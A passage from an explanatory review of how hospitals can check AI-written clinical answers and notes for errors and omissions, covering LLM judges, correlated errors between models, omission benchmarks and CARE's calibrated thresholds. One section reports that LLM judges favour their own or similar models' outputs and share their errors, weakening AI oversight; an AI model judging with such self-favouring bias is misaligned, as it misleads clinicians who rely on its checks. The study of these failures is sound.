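The real fault was that the answer contradicted itself. It first told the woman to stop taking isotretinoin after a positive pregnancy test, but its conclusion told her to stop immediately. The pharmacists thought she should stop at once, without waiting for a test. A separate prompt for finding inconsistencies missed this one and produced suggestions about more sensitive pregnancy tests and mental health support. Checking claims one at a time is poorly suited to finding contradictions, because each instruction can look reasonable by itself.

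Ryan and colleagues also wrote 20 short statements, ten of them false. One false statement was "Sumatriptan is used to treat dizziness and drowsiness"; the drug treats migraine. GPT-4o classified all 20 correctly, and OpenBioLLM-70B got 19. Ten false statements are too few to establish a high detection rate, because a checker that catches only 70% of such errors would catch all ten about once in 35 attempts. The statements are also much simpler than most clinical advice.

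The pharmacists took a mean of 18 minutes to check the isotretinoin answer, and GPT-4o took 42 seconds. OpenBioLLM-70B, which the team ran on a rented graphics chip, took 33 minutes.

MEDEC is a harder test, made up of physician-labelled clinical texts that each contain either no error or exactly one. Every error replaces correct information with incorrect information. There is no source document, so a checker has to rely on medical knowledge and the rest of the text.

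Fox and colleagues ran an LLM judge on 300 of these texts, 156 with an error and 144 without. Its AUC was 0.81. At a 10% false-alarm rate, it caught 51.3% of the errors. If 100 of 1,000 answers were faulty, a judge with these rates would catch 51 and wrongly flag 90 sound ones, so only 36% of its flags would be correct.

Changing the prompt didn't make the judge better at telling errors from sound texts. With thresholds fixed in advance, one version of the prompt caught 87.8% of the errors but flagged 52.8% of the sound texts. Adding an instruction to check for completeness raised these figures to 96.8% and 72.9%. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the two versions caught the same share of errors, so the longer prompt had only made the judge flag more texts, with or without errors.

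Fox and colleagues designed the judge to compare notes with transcripts and ran it without step-by-step reasoning. A newer model that can reason step by step and consult medical references might do considerably better. Still, MEDEC is probably a better test of how well a judge spots errors in clinical prose than the 20 short statements are.

### When agreement is weak evidence

A second model adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their mistakes are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If the first model also accepts every false claim that the second accepts, this rises to 5%.

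Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express this with a formula. If *a* and *b* are the two error rates and *r* is the correlation between the errors, the share of false claims that both models accept is:

*ab* + *r* √(*a*(1 − *a*) *b*(1 − *b*))

Across 15 open-weight models tested on general true-or-false claims, the average correlation between the models' answers was about 0.25. In the example, a correlation of that size raises the chance that both models are wrong from 0.5% to about 2.1%. Two models are still better than one, but that chance is about four times what a hospital would expect if it assumed the models' errors were independent.

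Buying the checker from a different company may do little to stop it from accepting the same false claims as the model it checks. Gorbett and colleagues tested this using probes, which estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates mattered at least as much as their families, so a hospital should probably choose a more accurate checker over one from a different family.

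A more accurate checking model misses fewer errors overall, but a larger share of the errors it misses may be ones the first model also makes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable.

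A different kind of checker may not solve this either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of another type of automated judge.

Tan and colleagues found more encouraging results. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time, and adding signals from a second model improved their detector. The studies may differ partly because these questions had open-ended answers, which can be wrong in far more ways than a checker's decision to accept or reject a claim.

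Gorbett and colleagues cite earlier work showing that language models prefer their own outputs, and *Great Models Think Alike* warns that language models, when judging, favour models similar to themselves. This bias may have affected CHECK, where Llama judged its own answers about trials, and the isotretinoin study, where GPT-4o checked its own advice. Neither study measured the bias's effect on its results.

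A hospital can detect some of the errors two models share, even if it doesn't know the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues propose giving both models a claim and its opposite, for example that isotretinoin is safe in pregnancy and that it is unsafe. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, the team exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors with this method. It can't expose an error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

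In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026) gave five models 100 multiple-choice questions in English and Turkish. The models were current in February 2026 and came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Only 23 of the 1,000 answers were wrong. Five questions received more than one wrong answer, and for each of these the wrong answers were all the same.

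That is less striking than it sounds, because a model that gives the same wrong answer in both languages counts as two errors. Fewer than three models may have missed three of the five questions. The other two questions had five errors each, so at least three models must have gotten each one wrong. One of these involved calculating a woman's risk of carrying Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and the other asked for the smallest human chromosome. The correct answer is chromosome 21, but half the responses named chromosome 22, as older textbooks do. Asking more models might only have produced more wrong answers, whereas a database of chromosome lengths would have given the right one.

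## Finding what the text leaves out

Most of the checkers described so far examine only what a text contains, so they could pass the Stanford answer that left out a cardiology patient's pacemaker. To catch that omission, a checker has to compare the answer with what it should have contained.

### Nothing to point at

An LLM judge can compare a wrong dose with the transcript, but a missing allergy leaves no words in the note to compare.

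*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect outside medicine by giving language models an original document and an edited copy. The models scored between 86.2% and 99.5% at finding inserted text on F1, which combines detection rate and precision. Their scores fell by an average of 56.9% when they had to find deleted text. The suggested cause is that attention, the mechanism that relates parts of a model's input to each other, has no words to work on in a gap. Marking each deletion with a placeholder recovered much of the loss, but a hospital can't use this fix because it would already have to know where the gaps were.

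*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Wenhui Chen, Jianlin Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. The models caught wrongly inserted items six to seven times as often as missing ones. A model can test each item on the list, but it has to think of a missing item unprompted. Larger models did better at both tasks but remained much worse at listing the right answers than at judging them.

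### Notes with one known gap

In August 2026 Fox and colleagues released a benchmark that tests whether LLM judges can find omissions in clinical notes. It uses 112 of the consultations from their audit of three scribes. Many come with a clinician's note, but the team couldn't treat those notes as correct. A model compared 98 of them with their transcripts and found that every note had at least one discrepancy that could affect the reader's understanding or the patient's care. These discrepancies averaged 10.7 per note for the UK consultations and 7.1 for the US ones.

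The team therefore built its own test notes:

1. A model listed the facts in each transcript that a complete note should contain, without seeing any note. Three further model calls checked the list.
2. A model used the list to correct the clinician's note, which produced a "clean" note.
3. The team deleted one fact from a copy of the clean note.
4. Models from two different companies checked that the fact was gone, that nothing else was missing and that the note still read naturally.

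Deleting a fact was hard because the clean clinical notes stated 32% of their facts in more than one place. In one early attempt, the note's conclusions still contained "No clinical signs of pulmonary oedema [fluid in the lungs] today" after the deletion. When the team tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed the checks.

The main test set has 293 omission pairs, each with a clean note and a copy with one fact removed. The copy retains no trace of the fact in 150 pairs, a fragment of it in 86, and the whole fact elsewhere in the note in 57. Another 202 pairs contain a commission error, either an added statement (95) or an altered one (107).

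The **paired measure** is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note lower than its clean version. As with the AUC, ties count half and random scoring gives 0.5. One judge scored the flawed note lower in 27% of the omission pairs, the same in 63% and higher in 10%, so its result was 0.27 + 0.63/2 = 0.585.

A hospital never has the clean version of a note with an omission, so the paired measure is an upper limit on how well a judge could perform in practice. Fox and colleagues therefore also report how often each judge flags a single note with an omission and how often it flags a clean one.

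### What eight judges caught

The team tested eight versions of an LLM judge, all using the same GPT model. The versions differed in what the judge had to check, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether the team used one answer or combined eight.

| Judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired, commission errors | Paired, omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms |
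|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Accuracy | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
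| Accuracy and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The paired results run from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Half of these judges were not instructed to look for omissions, so their failure to find any is unsurprising. Results from the other half are more informative, and the best of those judges reached only 0.634. Its AUC on single notes was 0.575 for omissions, compared with 0.81 for the wrong statements in MEDEC.

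The commission pairs were built in an earlier round, which might have made them easier. The gap widened slightly when the team compared them with only the newly built omission pairs.

### Remedies that mostly moved the threshold

The table also shows the effects of three of the attempted remedies. Asking about completeness made the judge flag more notes, both those with omissions and clean ones. The yes/no judges that checked completeness caught about 40% of omissions but also flagged about 32% of clean notes. Switching from yes/no answers to scores reduced both detection and false alarms. Combining eight answers raised the paired result by 0.036 on average and made little difference to single notes.

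Rewording the prompt helped a little in one case. A judge that the team's company, Composo, uses in its own product was originally told that omissions are not errors. With that instruction, it flagged 16.4% of notes with an omission. Deleting the instruction lowered this to 13.1%, while explicitly telling the judge to report important omissions raised it to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% with all three prompts, so the gain was real, but the paired result was still only 0.556.

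The team also tried GEPA, an automatic method for improving prompts that runs a prompt on examples, has a second model read the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeps the versions that do better. In one search, the winning prompt detected 25.0% of omissions in the 20 consultations used to choose it, compared with 2.1% for the starting prompt, with the same false-alarm rate. On 47 consultations the search had never used, the winning prompt detected 8.4% and the starting prompt 13.0%, again with equal false-alarm rates. The judge gave one answer per note in the search and eight in the final test. A hospital that tuned a prompt on a few dozen of its own notes could easily make the same mistake of choosing one that does better on those notes but worse on new ones.

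An earlier search had produced a more useful prompt, which told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The prompt did poorly at first, when the team had switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning and capped its answers at 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words). Those settings left little room to follow the instruction.

### Listing the facts first

"Is anything missing?" is an open question. "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" is a closed one that a judge can answer by looking. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that turns the open question into a series of closed ones:

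1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A judge decides whether each fact is fully present, partly present or absent in the note.
4. A model takes a second look at the facts that seem to be absent.
5. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent, and names the fact.

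The list accounts for only part of the improvement. On the 47 consultations kept out of the searches, an ordinary judge had a paired result of 0.570 on omissions. Adding the list to its prompt, while still asking for a single score, raised this to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline that gave a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.786.

How the verdicts are combined also matters, because averaging them hides omissions. One missing fact out of 38 lowers a note's coverage by less than three percentage points, and coverage varies by about as much among clean notes. At a false alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts.

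The team then returned to the prompt from the earlier search and let the model reason. This judge lists the facts, checks them and returns a score in a single call. It flags a note if the score is below 10 out of 10 in at least two of three runs.

| | Pipeline | Single long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 24.6% (72 of 293) | 36.9% (108 of 293) |
| False alarms | 2.7% (3 of 112) | 6.2% (7 of 112) |
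| Critical omissions detected | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the clinician sees | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

The $0.046 probably covers one run. If so, the majority vote would cost about $0.14, which is still less than a third of the pipeline's price.

Suppose 154 of 1,000 notes have an omission, the same share as in the scribe audit. At these rates, the pipeline would catch 38 of them and raise 23 false alarms, while the single prompt would catch 57 and raise 52 false alarms. But a clinician has to go back to the whole transcript to check each flag from the single prompt, whereas a pipeline flag takes seconds to check. If a clinic has little time for review, the pipeline may be the better choice despite its price.

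Both methods miss most omissions. They catch them at close to the rate of the physicians who edited AI-drafted messages, who caught a quarter to a third. The pipeline is also weak at detecting invented content, because adding a false statement doesn't remove any true fact. A hospital would therefore need to run an ordinary accuracy judge alongside it.

### Does the pipeline succeed by copying the benchmark?

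The team sells evaluation tools and designed the pipeline it recommends. However, its own commercial judge was among those that did badly. It has also published the test pairs, the prompts and the judges' verdicts, so others can repeat the work. The test's design is a bigger concern than the team's commercial interest.

The benchmark and the pipeline both begin by having the same model list the facts in a transcript. The pipeline might therefore do well because it recreates the benchmark's answer key, including any odd choices about which facts belong in a note.

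Fox and colleagues reply that a cruder method, which used different prompts and a different model to list the facts, had a paired result of 0.801, about the same as the pipeline's. They also report that the model that wrote the benchmark's lists recovered 646 of 650 facts written down by the people who invented a set of consultations. These results make it unlikely that the pipeline depends on shared prompts or a shared model. But the cruder method also lists facts from the transcript, so its success can't show that clinicians would consider the missing facts important.

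The team also cites a physician's review of ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed. The physician judged whether a particular fact was in each note, without knowing which system had flagged it or whether anyone had edited the note. The physician agreed with the pipeline all ten times. In six of the notes, the team had deliberately removed the fact. The removed facts included a clindamycin allergy and a positive Murphy's sign (pain on pressing below the right ribs, which suggests an inflamed gallbladder).

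The physician was Sebastian Fox, the lead author, who had designed the test. The review supports the claim that the deleted facts were gone, but is weak evidence about their importance. In a separate blind review of ten facts that had triggered the pipeline's alarm, Fox graded only one as critical. After seeing the model's grades and reasons, Fox graded six as critical and judged all ten worth recording. Nobody outside the team has checked whether clinicians would want the benchmark's omissions corrected.

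### A different judge model

The ordinary judges may have done badly partly because the team had switched off their reasoning to keep them fast and cheap. With reasoning set to high, the plain prompt about accuracy and completeness rose from 0.570 to 0.670 on the paired measure. The long prompt, which includes an instruction to list facts, scored 0.669 with the same setting, so the instruction did not help the judge rank the notes. It did lead the judge to give nearly all clean notes a perfect 10, which made a simple flagging rule possible. The pipeline still scored higher, at 0.786.

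The team also repeated two of the eight designs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can't run with reasoning fully off. When asked once for a score on accuracy and completeness, Gemini detected 19.9% of omissions with 2.1% false alarms, compared with 4.7% and 5.7% for the GPT judge. Counting any score below 10 as a flag raised Gemini's detection rate to 44.9% and its false alarms to 9.6%. Gemini was still much better at detecting commission errors than omissions, with paired results of 0.96 and 0.68.

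On the 47 reserved consultations, a pipeline with Gemini as the checker detected 22.1% of omissions, and Gemini with the plain prompt detected 16.5%, both with 2.1% false alarms. A lead of under six points is small for a system with several more steps. The claim that judges do little better than chance on single notes therefore applies to the fast GPT judge and probably not to stronger models. A hospital should try a plain prompt on a current reasoning model before paying for a pipeline, though the pipeline has the advantage of naming the missing fact.

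### Real notes from scribes

Fox and colleagues also ran three of the judges on notes from their scribe audit. They used 87 notes with a verified omission and 174 in which the audit had found no errors, and kept the flagging rules from the benchmark.

| Judge | Omissions detected, benchmark | False alarms, benchmark | Omissions detected, real notes | False alarms, real notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
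| Best of the eight | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single long prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The pipeline found an average of 2.0 missing facts per real note, compared with 1.1 in the benchmark. Some of the false alarms may be omissions that the audit's strict standard excluded, so the true false-alarm rates could be lower. The detection rates may overstate how well the single prompt finds omissions, because many of the 87 notes also had other errors and there is no way to tell from a low score which error caused it.

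Flagging every note that the single prompt scored below 10 failed because only 56% of the supposedly clean notes scored 10. The false-alarm rate also ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes. Flagging only notes that scored below 8 gave a detection rate of 32.2% and a false-alarm rate of 5.2%, but the team found that threshold using the same notes, so it may do worse on new ones. A hospital would have to set its own threshold for each scribe it uses.

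The pipeline's result on real notes is the best evidence against the claim that it copies the benchmark, because nobody had planted the omissions in those notes. It flagged 45 of the 87 notes, and in 34 of those 45 it identified a fact that the audit had also found missing. The figure of 34 is approximate because software matched the facts by their wording.

### When the fact survives elsewhere

Neither method can detect the omission when a note has lost the main statement of a fact but still mentions the fact elsewhere. The benchmark has 57 such notes, and the pipeline flagged none of them. The single prompt flagged four, or 7%, which is about the same as its false-alarm rate.

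The surviving statement was under a different heading in 55 of 61 cases, counting a few outside the main test set. A clinician might reasonably say that nothing is missing from these notes, but a doctor who checks only the allergy list will miss an allergy mentioned only in the plan. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately. That seems worthwhile for allergies and current medicines, which clinicians often look up without reading the whole note. For most other facts, flagging every missing repetition would probably annoy clinicians and make notes longer.

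### When there is no transcript

A judge can check a scribe's note for omissions against the transcript, but an answer to a patient's question has no such source, so the judge has to decide what a complete answer would include. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this at Johns Hopkins University with three models and two sets of answers to medical questions.

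The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers, so the judges would have saved them almost no work. In one of the two sets, GPT-4.1 had decided which answers were complete by applying criteria that clinicians wrote. In the other set, clinicians had marked the omissions themselves, and no judge had an AUC above 0.56.

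DeLucia and colleagues conclude that giving the judge worked examples only makes it flag more answers. On one set, GPT-5 Mini caught more incomplete answers with the examples while its AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.58, which fits that conclusion. The result for Llama 3.3 70B fits less well, because its AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63 in the same test.

One of their methods resembles the approach that worked for scribes. The judge wrote a checklist for each question and then checked the answer against it. On the answers that clinicians had marked directly, the AUC was 0.50 or 0.51 for all three models. GPT-5 Mini caught every incomplete answer this way, but it flagged nearly every answer, and only 34% of its flags were correct, the same as the share of incomplete answers in the set. Listing facts first seems to help much less when the model has to invent the list than when a source determines it.

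When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, GPT-5 Mini compared their reasons. It found that they fully agreed on what was missing in only about a quarter of cases and had nothing in common in 30%. For one answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician listed a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge listed missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. A system that revised the answer using only the judge's list would have left out the clinician's warning.

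### Learning what belongs in a summary

A hospital record poses the opposite problem, because it contains far more than any summary should include. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) used notes from 5,000 hospital stays, averaging about 580 sentences each. Their system learns which sentences matter from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use.

GPT-5-mini labelled every sentence in the notes by whether the clinician's summary reflected it, and the team trained a much smaller model to predict those labels. For a new AI-written summary, the small model picks the 100 most important sentences in the patient's notes, and an LLM judge checks whether the summary covers each one. The system presents the uncovered sentences as possible omissions. The check takes 18 to 20 seconds and costs between $0.03 and $0.13, and the cost of the LLM judge doesn't grow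 with the length of the record.

Two clinicians reviewed the system's top ten suggestions for each of 25 AI-written summaries, along with ten from a comparison system. The comparison system, modelled on a Stanford checker called CARE, used GPT-5-mini to rate the importance of every sentence.

| | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini rates every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions reviewed | 250 | 250 |
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 (56%) | 83 (33%) |
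| Confirmed by both | 71 (28%) | 17 (7%) |

Learning from past summaries clearly worked better than asking a model what mattered. But the clinicians disagreed about 70 of OmitEHR's 250 suggestions, and a hospital that required both to agree with a flag would count 72% of the flags as wrong. The clinicians also saw a short explanation of each suggestion written by a language model, which may have made some omissions seem more important. The team included no suggestions known to be wrong, so it couldn't measure how readily the clinicians would agree with a bad one.

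The study measured how many suggestions were correct, but not what share of all omissions the system found. Measuring that share would have required clinicians to read every record in full. Also, if clinicians at this hospital habitually left something important out of their summaries, the system would learn from its training to treat it as unimportant.

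## Setting the alarm threshold and reviewing the flags

A hospital that uses a checker has to decide how suspicious an output must look before a clinician sees an alarm. A lower threshold catches more errors but takes up more of clinicians' time.

### What to expect from 1,000 notes

The table applies the two omission checkers' benchmark rates to 1,000 notes. The single long prompt had a detection rate of 36.9% and a false alarm rate of 6.2%, and the pipeline had rates of 24.6% and 2.7%. In the first two rows, 154 notes have an omission, matching the rate Fox and colleagues found in their scribe audit. In the last two rows, a rarer error affects 20 notes.

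| Checker | Faulty notes | Correct flags | False flags | Faulty notes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single long prompt | 154 | 57 | 52 | 97 |
| Pipeline | 154 | 38 | 23 | 116 |
| Single long prompt | 20 | 7 | 61 | 13 |
| Pipeline | 20 | 5 | 26 | 15 |

About half of the single prompt's flags are correct when 154 notes are faulty, but about nine in ten are false when only 20 notes are faulty. For at least half the flags to be correct, the share of faulty notes must be at least *F*/(*D* + *F*), where *D* is the detection rate and *F* is the false-alarm rate. This minimum is 14.4% for the single prompt and 9.9% for the pipeline, so the audit's 15.4% is only just high enough for the single prompt.

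Passing the check is weak evidence that a note is complete. The single prompt passes 891 of the 1,000 notes, and 97 of those have an omission. That is 10.9%, compared with 15.4% of all notes. Among notes that the pipeline passes, 12.4% have an omission.

The pipeline's flags are also quicker to check, because they name the missing fact. If rereading a transcript takes five minutes and looking for a named fact takes one, the single prompt's 109 flags would take about nine hours to review, or almost ten minutes per omission found. The pipeline's 61 flags would take about an hour, or about a minute and a half per omission.

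These figures are illustrative, because the rates come from notes the team built for a benchmark. At the rates Fox and colleagues measured on real scribe notes, the single prompt would flag 505 of the 1,000 notes, 374 of them wrongly. With the threshold the team later chose for the real notes, it would raise 50 correct flags and 44 false ones, and miss 104 omissions.

### How CARE turns scores into flags

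Fox and colleagues set the single prompt's threshold by looking at its scores on one set of notes, and it failed on the next set. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a way to choose thresholds that comes with a statistical guarantee. Their system, built mainly at Stanford, checks AI-written summaries in four steps:

1. GPT-5 labels a set of calibration documents. It marks each summary sentence as supported by the source or not. It also marks each source sentence as important or not, with a human-written summary as a guide, and as covered by the AI summary or not. An important sentence that the summary doesn't cover counts as an omission.
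2. GPT-5-mini, a cheaper model, scores the same sentences without seeing the human-written summary. It rates each sentence five times as 1, 0.5 or 0, and the system averages the ratings.
3. The software compares the scores with the labels and chooses thresholds that keep missed errors below a target.
4. In use, only GPT-5-mini runs. The clinician sees red flags on summary sentences that may be unsupported and blue flags on source sentences that the summary may have left out.

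One test document is a follow-up visit by a 58-year-old man. Its summary states that a nurse will review his medications and explain how to take them, a sentence GPT-5 had labelled as unsupported. GPT-5-mini gave the sentence a support score of 0.5, below the threshold of 0.7, so CARE flagged it. CARE flagged six of the 33 summary sentences, and two of those six were unsupported. It also flagged six of the 38 turns in the conversation, and two of those six were omissions.

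### The rule for hallucinations

CARE counts a summary as a failure if it contains at least one hallucinated sentence without a flag. The user chooses a target α, the highest acceptable chance of a failure. With *n* calibration documents, a threshold is acceptable if:

*n*/(*n* + 1) × (share of calibration documents that fail) + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

CARE tries thresholds from 0 to 1 and uses the lowest acceptable one, because a lower threshold means fewer flags. This method is called conformal risk control.

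For summaries of consultations, the team had 86 calibration documents and set α to 0.15. If CARE leaves a hallucination unflagged in *k* of these documents, the left side of the rule equals (*k* + 1)/87. The rule therefore allows at most 12 such documents, which give 13/87, or 0.149. Thirteen would give 14/87, or 0.161, which is above α.

The added 1 represents the next document, which nobody has labelled. The rule counts it as a failure, which can only make the threshold stricter. If the next document comes from the same population as the other 86, it is equally likely to be any one of the 87. So if no more than 15% of the 87 fail, the next document has at most a 15% chance of failing.

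A stricter target requires more labelled documents. At α = 0.01, a hospital would need at least 99, because with fewer, 1/(*n* + 1) alone would exceed the target. A target of 0.15 is lenient for anything dangerous, since it allows an unflagged hallucination in about one summary in seven. Bedi and colleagues call it a moderate example and don't recommend it for clinical use.

The guarantee holds no matter how poor the scoring model is, but a poor model can cause so many sentences to be flagged that the flags are useless. When the team replaced GPT-5-mini with Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that a hospital can run on its own computers, CARE met the target by flagging every sentence of every summary.

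### Why the two omission thresholds have to be set together

CARE flags a source sentence as a possible omission only if its importance score and its non-coverage score both reach their thresholds. CARE also measures failure differently, by calculating the share of true omissions it left unflagged in each document. The target limits the average of those shares.

Setting the thresholds one after the other breaks the guarantee. Suppose an importance threshold catches 88 of 100 omissions. It misses 12, which is within a 15% target. If a separately chosen coverage threshold then removes 30 of those 88, the system has missed 42 omissions. When Bedi and colleagues added an uncalibrated coverage threshold to a calibrated importance threshold, the average share of missed omissions rose to between 18.8% and 49.8% across their five datasets.

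CARE instead tests pairs of thresholds. Each threshold has 21 possible values, which gives 441 pairs. With so many pairs, some would do well by luck, so the software tests them in an order fixed in advance rather than picking the one that looks best. It starts with the pair that flags every source sentence and moves towards stricter ones. For each pair, it tests whether the data rule out an average miss rate above 15%, and it stops at the first pair that fails. From the pairs that passed, it uses the one that produces the fewest flags. This gives 95% confidence that the average miss rate is no higher than 15%.

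This test needs at least 19 calibration documents. A pair passes only if its *p*-value is 0.05 or below. With *n* documents, a pair that misses nothing in any of them has a *p*-value of 0.85 to the power *n*, the lowest possible. That is 0.054 for 18 documents and 0.046 for 19. With fewer than 19 documents, CARE flags the whole source.

Calibrating CARE on more documents leaves the clinician fewer flags to review. For consultations, it flagged 34 source sentences per document when calibrated on 25 documents, 22 with 50 and 15 with all 86. The team suggests that most of the benefit comes from the first 50 to 100 documents.

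### Results on five datasets

The team tested CARE on summaries written by Llama 3.3 70B, with a target of 15% for both kinds of error. They averaged the results over 100 random splits of each dataset into calibration and test documents.

| Text summarised | Summary sentences flagged | Summaries with an unflagged hallucination | Source sentences flagged | Share of omissions missed per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
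| Consultations | 14% | 12.2% | 29% (15 of 52) | 5.7% |
| Hospital stays | 14% | 12.5% | 62% (71 of 115) | 10.4% |
| Chest X-ray reports | 24% | 5.7% | 26% (2 of 8) | 2.0% |
| Discharge records | 23% | 12.8% | 66% (236 of 359) | 9.1% |
| Research articles | 8% | 6.8% | 72% (122 of 169) | 7.4% |

Every average met the target. The number of hallucination flags also looks manageable, at one to eight sentences per summary. Systems that control the same risk by withholding doubtful summaries had to withhold 28% to 84% of all summaries.

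The omission flags are much harder to use on long texts. For a discharge record, a clinician would have to read 236 of the 359 source sentences. Clinicians in the team's review study spent about eight seconds per source sentence, including time spent editing the summary, so 236 sentences would take about half an hour. About a fifth of the flagged sentences repeat earlier ones, so hiding duplicates would help a little.

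The workload is high because GPT-5-mini is not good enough at telling omissions from other sentences. On hospital stays, CARE caught 89.5% of all omissions by flagging 62% of the sentences, but flagging the same share at random would have caught about 62%. Calibrating the threshold to meet a target doesn't make the scores more informative.

Even with this many flags, CARE missed at least one omission in 63% of hospital stays and 94% of discharge records. The guarantee still holds because it limits only the average share of omissions missed. A long record can contain dozens of omissions, so CARE can catch most of them and still miss an important one.

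A hospital with a newer summarising model may also get more red flags than the table suggests. When GPT-5 wrote the consultation summaries, CARE had to flag 62% of their sentences to stay within the target, compared with 14% when Llama wrote them. Bedi and colleagues suggest the newer models' summaries contain more sentences that GPT-5-mini rates as only partly supported.

The computing cost is small by comparison. CARE costs about three cents per consultation and 87 cents per discharge record, including the cost of writing the summary.

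### The 75 clinician reviews

Bedi and colleagues also tested whether the flags helped people. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 summaries of consultations or hospital stays. They highlighted important source sentences that each summary had left out, then edited the summary. CARE's flags were visible in a randomly chosen 37 of the 75 reviews.

| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician or flagged by CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |
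| Omissions highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

An omission counts as covered if CARE flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the flag, so the rise from 50.4% to 79.0% is less impressive than it looks. Coverage from the clinicians' own highlights rose by about ten percentage points, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

The flags don't seem to have improved the finished summaries. When GPT-5 relabelled 70 of the edited summaries, the omission rate had fallen by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. Clinicians corrected 56% of hallucinated sentences in reviews with flags and 47% in reviews without them. But in the reviews with flags, they corrected unflagged hallucinations slightly more often than flagged ones (58% versus 51%), so the flags probably don't explain the difference.

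Only 17.7% of the omission flags were correct according to GPT-5's labels, or four or five of the roughly 25 flags per review. By the same labels, 15.2% of the clinicians' own highlights were correct. Either the clinicians highlighted a lot that didn't matter, or GPT-5's labels leave out much of what clinicians want in a summary.

All three clinicians co-authored the paper, and the flags came from an earlier version of CARE. One clinician rewrote most summaries from scratch and so used the flags less. The study shows that flags can point clinicians to more omissions without slowing the review, but it gives no good evidence that patients' notes would be better.

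### What the guarantee does not cover

CARE's guarantee is an average over many documents, so it gives no assurance about any single patient. CARE caught every omission in most consultations, but it missed every omission in at least 1% of consultations, typically those with only one to find.

An average can also hide a group of patients for whom the checker works badly. Suppose it fails on 10% of ordinary consultations and 60% of those that involve an interpreter. If one consultation in ten involves an interpreter, the overall failure rate is 15%, and the checker meets its target. A hospital would have to measure the failure rate separately for each group it was concerned about.

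The guarantee also requires new documents to resemble the calibration documents. When the team calibrated CARE on short discharge records and tested it on long ones, the share of summaries with an unflagged hallucination rose to 17.5%. The omission thresholds were more robust, meeting the target in 19 of 20 tests in which the team calibrated on one dataset and tested on another. But CARE's omission results were well below 15% to begin with, so they could worsen and still meet the target. A hospital that changes its summarising model or its note templates should calibrate again.

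The most serious gap is probably that CARE limits the errors GPT-5 labelled, which may differ from the errors a clinician would find. Two clinicians independently labelled 46 of the documents. In the consultation summaries, GPT-5 caught only about half of the sentences they considered hallucinated. CARE's share of missed omissions in the same consultations was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, so it met the 15% target by only one clinician's labels.

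Somewhat reassuringly, CARE flagged 73 of the 83 sentences in the same data that the clinicians had labelled as hallucinated, including some that GPT-5 had passed. But most of the 46 documents had also been used to set the thresholds, so CARE may catch a smaller share in new documents.

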